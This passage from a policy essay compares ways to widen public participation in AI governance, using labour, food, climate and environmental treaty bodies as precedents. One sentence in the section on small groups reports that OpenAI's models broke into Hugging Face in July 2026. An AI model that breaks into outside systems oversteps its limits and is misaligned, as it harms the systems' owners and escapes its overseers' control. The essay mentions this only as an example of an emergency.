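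The people who take part in these trials differ from the public in ways that sampling only partly corrects. A lottery gives everyone a chance of being invited, but most invitees decline, often because they have jobs, children or no interest in the subject. Organisers can then pick a final group with the right mix of ages and incomes, but they can't easily correct for everyone in it being willing to give up several weekends to discuss AI. Open online consultations have a bigger problem, since a campaign group can ask its supporters to take part. The French consultation's 10,000 volunteers may well represent the public less accurately than Belgium's 60 participants.

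The sponsor's choice of question can matter even more than the choice of participants. Company trials have mostly asked how a chatbot should behave, which is useful to ask and poses little risk to the company. Most Americans in the October 2026 poll thought AI was developing too fast, but the rules of the Anthropic trial excluded that view, because moderators removed statements that the company couldn't act on by changing the model's constitution. Participants could vote for a friendlier chatbot, but a proposal that Anthropic stop training more powerful ones would presumably have counted as irrelevant.

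## Institutional changes that could widen participation

The sponsor of a one-off trial can choose the question and ignore the answer. Changing an institution's rules can have a longer-lasting effect, because later organisers have to follow them too. International bodies that deal with labour, food, climate and the environment have already tried most of the changes people now propose for AI. Each change addresses a particular obstacle. Travel money, for example, helps a group that can't afford the trip but not one that the rules exclude.

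### Votes for workers and employers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, gives people outside government a vote on international law. Under the ILO's constitution, each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. Each delegate votes individually, so a union official can vote against her own government. If a government fills only one of the two non-government seats, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government gains little by sending an employer delegate without a worker delegate.

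Adopting a convention takes two thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 member states sent full delegations, governments would hold 374 of the 748 votes. Even if they all agreed, they would need at least 125 votes from employers or workers. Governments and workers together could outvote united employers, but employers and workers could not pass a convention without some government votes. Employers and workers also hold half the seats on the Governing Body, which sets the conference's agenda.

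In June 2026 this system produced binding rules on automated management. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that delegates adopted Convention No. 193, on work arranged through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention covers taxi drivers and couriers, as well as people who label data or moderate content online, whose work AI developers rely on. Companies must tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a serious automated decision, such as a suspension, and for a review that involves a human.

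None of the AI summits has produced a binding rule of this kind. Employers' representatives had argued for more flexible rules, but only eight votes were cast against the final text, so they evidently didn't oppose it as a bloc. However, nearly 300 of the 748 possible votes don't appear in the result, and the totals don't show whose they were.

The convention will bind only the countries that ratify it. But the ILO's constitution requires every member to put a new convention before its parliament or other competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases. When the Governing Body asks, members that haven't ratified must report what is preventing them. These duties apply even to the United States and New Zealand, which voted against the convention. Governments that endorse an AI declaration could accept a similar duty with little added burden, and it would give domestic campaigners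 a date to prepare for.

The International Labour Conference is well attended, but some groups are poorly represented. The *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026* (2026) by ICTU, the Irish trade union federation, records more than 5,700 delegates from the 187 member states. According to Development and Cooperation's *A reform agenda for the ILO*, unions normally represent only people in formal employment, while about 90% of employment in India is informal. *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?* (La Hovary, 2015) describes repeated failed attempts to admit other groups, beginning in the 1920s with one to give cooperatives a formal role. The committee that checks delegates' credentials had only ever rejected the workers' delegate from Myanmar.

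Informal workers had some say on Convention 193, although only the official delegates could vote. The Ford Foundation's *A Seat at the Table, a Voice on the Floor* describes how support groups helped platform workers, including data labellers, argue their case during the negotiations.

Giving groups votes also makes deadlock more likely. In 2012 the employers' and workers' groups disagreed over whether ILO law protects a right to strike, and in 2023 the ILO asked the International Court of Justice to decide. Changing the rules can take even longer. An amendment adopted in 1986 would abolish the ten Governing Body seats reserved for governments of major industrial countries. The ILO was still seeking ratifications 40 years later, according to its *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment*.

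An AI body that copied this model would have to decide who gets the seats. Workers and employers already have organisations that can choose a delegate, but people denied loans by an algorithm don't. The model would therefore work best for risks to jobs and working conditions, and much less well for fraud or loss of control.

### A channel that civil society runs itself

A host that chooses which campaigners may speak can leave out those it finds most inconvenient. In 2009, after a sharp rise in food prices, the UN Committee on World Food Security let civil society groups choose their own representatives. The groups set up a mechanism to do this, with places for small farmers, fishers, Indigenous peoples, landless people and others. Their representatives can speak during negotiations and propose wording, but only governments decide.

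The clearest numerical effect is on the committee's advisory group, where civil society received four seats and business one. Seat counts don't measure influence, but civil society groups also helped negotiate the committee's 2012 guidelines on rights to land, fisheries and forests, which is some evidence of it.

In 2021, however, the civil society mechanism refused to support new guidelines on food systems and nutrition that it had spent years negotiating, because it found them too weak, and governments adopted them anyway. That same year the UN held a large Food Systems Summit outside the committee, and many of the same groups boycotted it. A well-designed forum is therefore of limited use if powerful participants can take the discussion elsewhere. This is a particular danger for AI, where a government can choose between the UN, the summit series, the G7 and China's new organisation.

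Even so, the model would suit AI fairly well, because several civil society coalitions already work together on the UN Dialogue. If they chose their own representatives under published rules, the UN would not have to defend its selection. Those rules would have to stop a few large organisations from taking all the places.

### Travel money and balanced authorship

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, is open to nearly every government, but many could not afford to attend its meetings. In 2003 the UN's food and health agencies set up a trust fund to help. By the end of its first phase in 2015, it had paid for more than 2,000 people from over a hundred countries to take part.

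The fund was better at getting people to meetings than at helping them influence the standards. To contribute usefully, a delegate may need laboratory data from home and instructions from several ministries. Countries also struggled to keep attending once the money stopped. The second phase, which began in 2016, therefore moved most of the support into multi-year projects that strengthen food-standards work inside each country. Hickok and colleagues similarly argue that meaningful participation in AI takes more than paying for travel and organising events.

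The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) addresses a different imbalance, in who writes the reports that assess the evidence. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders select them. Under its rules, these leaders should consider region, gender and experience, and include authors from developing countries in each chapter team. The share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 37% in the fifth assessment to 44% in the sixth and 51% in the seventh, whose authors were chosen in 2025. Research in countries such as China and India also grew over this period, so the rules may not explain the whole increase.

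A similar rule could bring writers from Africa and Latin America into the *International AI Safety Report* within one edition, but it would not change the research the writers have to summarise. IPCC authors mostly assess studies in English from institutions in richer countries. They also work unpaid, which is harder for a lecturer with a heavy teaching load and no research assistant. A more balanced team can notice gaps in the literature, but filling them requires funding for new studies.

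### Legal rights to information and a reasoned decision

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions, gives people the right to take part without being invited. It has nearly 50 parties, almost all in Europe and Central Asia. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without explaining why, and the authority normally has a month to reply. For decisions such as permits for large industrial plants, the public must be able to comment while all options are still open. The authority must take due account of the comments and publish its decision with reasons. People can go to court if it breaks these rules.

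Members of the public can also complain to the treaty's compliance committee, and they have done so around 200 times. People do use this right, but each complaint also means that someone thought a government had broken the rules.

The system failed in Belarus, where the government closed Ecohome, an environmental group that had used the convention. The other parties suspended Belarus's privileges under the convention, and Belarus left it in 2022. Legal rights are therefore strongest where governments already accept some criticism.

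An AI version of the Aarhus Convention would have to deal with trade secrets. The convention lets authorities withhold commercially confidential information, but they must still release information on emissions relevant to protecting the environment. An AI law could likewise protect a company's training methods while requiring it to disclose serious incidents and failed safety tests. Because some test results would help criminals, the law would also need a security exception, with an independent official to check that companies weren't using it to hide embarrassing information.

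### Proposals for AI

| Proposal | Obstacle it addresses | Who could adopt it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society helps design the 2027 summit's agenda | Hosts choose the subjects | Swiss government | Committee on World Food Security |
| A lasting mandate and budget for the UN Dialogue | Short meetings and uncertain money | UN General Assembly | ILO's annual conference |
| Stricter conflict-of-interest rules | Distrust of expert panels | UN and its scientific panel | Cancer research reviews |
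| A duty to answer submissions with reasons | Organisers can ignore what people send | UN, regulators | Aarhus Convention |
| Public funding for independent groups | Lack of money, or dependence on a few donors | Governments | EU grants to environmental groups |
| Protection for employees who speak out | Outsiders can't see the evidence | Legislatures | Confidential reporting in aviation |
| Participation that grows with risk | No share in serious decisions | Regulators | None on this scale |

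The agenda for the 2027 Geneva summit is probably the easiest thing to change, since Switzerland can do so without a treaty. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions, and cite internet governance as a precedent. Alanoca and Okolo ask for civil society to help design the agenda and for dates that suit people from different regions. To put this into practice, Switzerland could let civil society choose a fixed share of the main sessions and publish which proposals it accepted and why.

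The next host could then drop the arrangement. The United Arab Emirates has said it will host in 2028, though this was unconfirmed in March 2026. A small permanent secretariat could pass the rules for participation from one host to the next and track whether countries keep their promises.

The UN Dialogue meets every year, but for only two days. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes this limit and points out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new regular budget. Written before the first meeting, the paper proposed online consultations, regional workshops and explicit targets for the balance of participants. It also proposed that the first two Dialogues prepare a global roadmap for AI governance, which governments would then negotiate in parts. The second Dialogue is due in May 2027.

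A regular budget would be the most useful part of a longer mandate, because it could pay for regional workshops that reach people who will never get to Geneva. Negotiating a text is riskier. It would give outsiders something to influence, but it could drive away governments that attended because nothing was binding. Under Camelli and de Mooij's plan, governments would keep full control of the outcome, so broader participation would mostly mean more people being heard.

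Members of the UN's scientific panel already disclose their interests. Disclosure alone can be too weak, but barring anyone with ties to an AI company would exclude many people who understand frontier models. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency has a sensible compromise. When it reviews whether a substance causes cancer, experts with a conflict of interest may attend as "invited specialists", who can share what they know but don't write about the cancer evidence or take part in the verdict. An AI panel could treat company scientists the same way. It would also need rules for people who depend on governments or on a single donor.

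Requiring institutions to answer submissions would help people who have already managed to contribute. UN staff, for example, could group the submissions to the Dialogue by argument and publish a response to each argument, saying what changed or why nothing did. In the United States, agencies must already respond to significant comments on regulations they propose.

American experience also shows that the main danger is fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI now makes such campaigns cheaper to run. Repeated copies of a letter should carry no extra weight if officials respond to each distinct argument and ignore how often it appears.

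Public money could make independent groups less dependent on AI companies and their investors, but government funding can also raise doubts about their independence. The European Commission gives environmental groups grants towards their running costs, and in 2025 conservative members of the European Parliament accused it of paying them to lobby. An independent board that awarded fixed grants for several years would reduce this problem. A ban on groups that get most of their income from one source would exclude many of the small groups that most need help.

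Protecting employees who raise concerns would help outsiders learn more about AI risks, though it would not change who attends meetings. Departing OpenAI staff once risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this practice in 2024 after it became public. A 2025 California law protects frontier AI developers' employees who report catastrophic dangers, but its main protections cover only staff whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. An engineer outside those roles who discovers a problem may have weaker protection.

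Aviation offers a model for less dramatic warnings. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Pilots have reason to trust NASA because it doesn't license or punish them. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, and the same would be true of a similar system for AI.

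*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes increasing public participation with the risk of each AI use. Low-risk uses would require public comments and hearings, and medium-risk uses would require citizens' panels or workshops. For high-risk uses, groups would share in binding decisions, with powers of veto and appeal. This would move people from consultation to partnership on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

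Spending more effort on more serious decisions makes sense, but the vetoes could backfire. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list seven kinds of participant, including industry and affected communities. If, hypothetically, each of the seven had a veto and independently approved 90% of sound proposals, all seven would approve only about 48% of them. That caution may be welcome when the proposal is to release a dangerous model, but industry could also veto a proposal to restrict one, which could keep the model on the market.

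Someone would also have to judge how risky each system is, and a company would have reason to understate it. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their plan relies on Western democratic conditions, that deliberation is expensive, and that it is unclear how to choose legitimate community representatives. They also see few ways to make powerful companies or governments comply. A trial with one city's welfare software would be a safer start than a veto over frontier models.

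### Plane tickets or salaries

Suppose a foundation has $120,000 a year to help civil society groups in lower-income countries take part in the UN Dialogue. All figures here are invented. A trip to the meeting costs $6,000, so the money could send 20 delegates for five days each. A local employee costs $30,000 a year, including office costs, so the money could instead pay one person in each of four countries to work 220 days a year.

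| Test | 20 delegates at one meeting | Four staff at home |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | Perhaps one side event | Regular meetings with unions, clinics or faith groups |
| Voice | Panels and informal talks with ministers, for a few days | Local news, hearings and written submissions all year |
| Funding | The foundation still pays for everything | Staff have time to look for local donors |
| Decision | No vote | No vote, but repeated contact with the officials who instruct the country's delegation |

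The travel grant buys 100 working days and the salaries buy 880. Travel would buy more days only if a local employee cost more than $264,000. Days are a crude measure, because one good conversation with a minister can achieve more than months of letters. But speaking time at these meetings is scarce. In Geneva, the high-level session for everyone outside government lasted an hour, or 3.6 seconds for each of the 1,000 organisations.

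Most of the money should therefore probably go to staff, as the Codex fund's change of approach also suggests. But staff who never travel may not learn how the negotiations work or meet possible allies. With the same $120,000, the foundation could pay three employees and still send five people to Geneva. It should choose the five early, so they have time to get visas and prepare a specific request.

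### The case for small groups

Broad participation can slow decisions, and some supporters give this too little attention. The ILO put platform work on its agenda in 2023 but did not agree on a convention until 2026, and it ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the people responding could not have waited for 193 governments to vote.

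Secrecy is another good reason to keep some groups small. A full description of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and companies may refuse to share unreleased models if dozens of delegations can see the results. Small groups also make sense because testing frontier models takes specialists whom most governments don't employ.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue on diplomatic grounds for starting with small groups. They think countries with similar interests can cooperate most deeply, and that larger groups have less common ground. In their view, agreement on military AI has to begin with the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible without them. They prefer many overlapping networks to one central body, because if some efforts fail, the rest can continue.

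Central bodies can fail as a whole. The World Internet Conference proposes the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a model for settling disputes over AI, but the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. An AI court that needed every major power's consent could stop working in the same way.

The case for small groups is strongest for emergencies, secret tests and deals between rivals. It is weaker for deciding which harms to test for or how much risk is acceptable, since those decisions usually take months anyway and need more than technical expertise. Members of a small group who share an employer or a way of thinking may also all overlook the same problem.

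The networks that Kerry and colleagues favour have a drawback too, since a small charity or ministry can't follow them all. Kerry and colleagues partly accept this objection. They want international standards bodies to give more access to civil society and to low- and middle-income countries, so that standards are more legitimate and meet a wider range of needs.

### Small groups with wider oversight

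Other fields have combined small groups with broad membership. About two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. A fund agreed in 1990 helped poorer countries pay to phase out the chemicals. Its governing committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, so the recipients also have a say in how the money is spent. Companies could sell substitutes for most of the banned chemicals, an advantage that AI agreements may lack.

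At the International Atomic Energy Agency, small teams of inspectors see confidential information about nuclear sites, while a board of 35 governments considers their conclusions and can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The wider membership doesn't need to know how every facility works to decide how to respond when a country breaks the rules.

The Paris Call's planned framework for evaluating models could divide the work in a similar way. A small technical team, including staff from AI safety institutes, would run the sensitive tests. A wider body with members from unions, consumer groups and lower-income countries would decide which harms the team should look for and how it should report the results. The wider body would receive the non-sensitive findings, and a few of its members with security clearance could check that the team wasn't withholding more than necessary.

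Emergencies would need a separate rule. The small group could act at once, for example by asking a company to suspend a model, but its decision would lapse after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless the wider body confirmed it. Without this limit, temporary powers could easily become permanent, and the people left out at the start would have to argue for inclusion later. The wider body would also receive a written account of what happened, with dangerous details removed.
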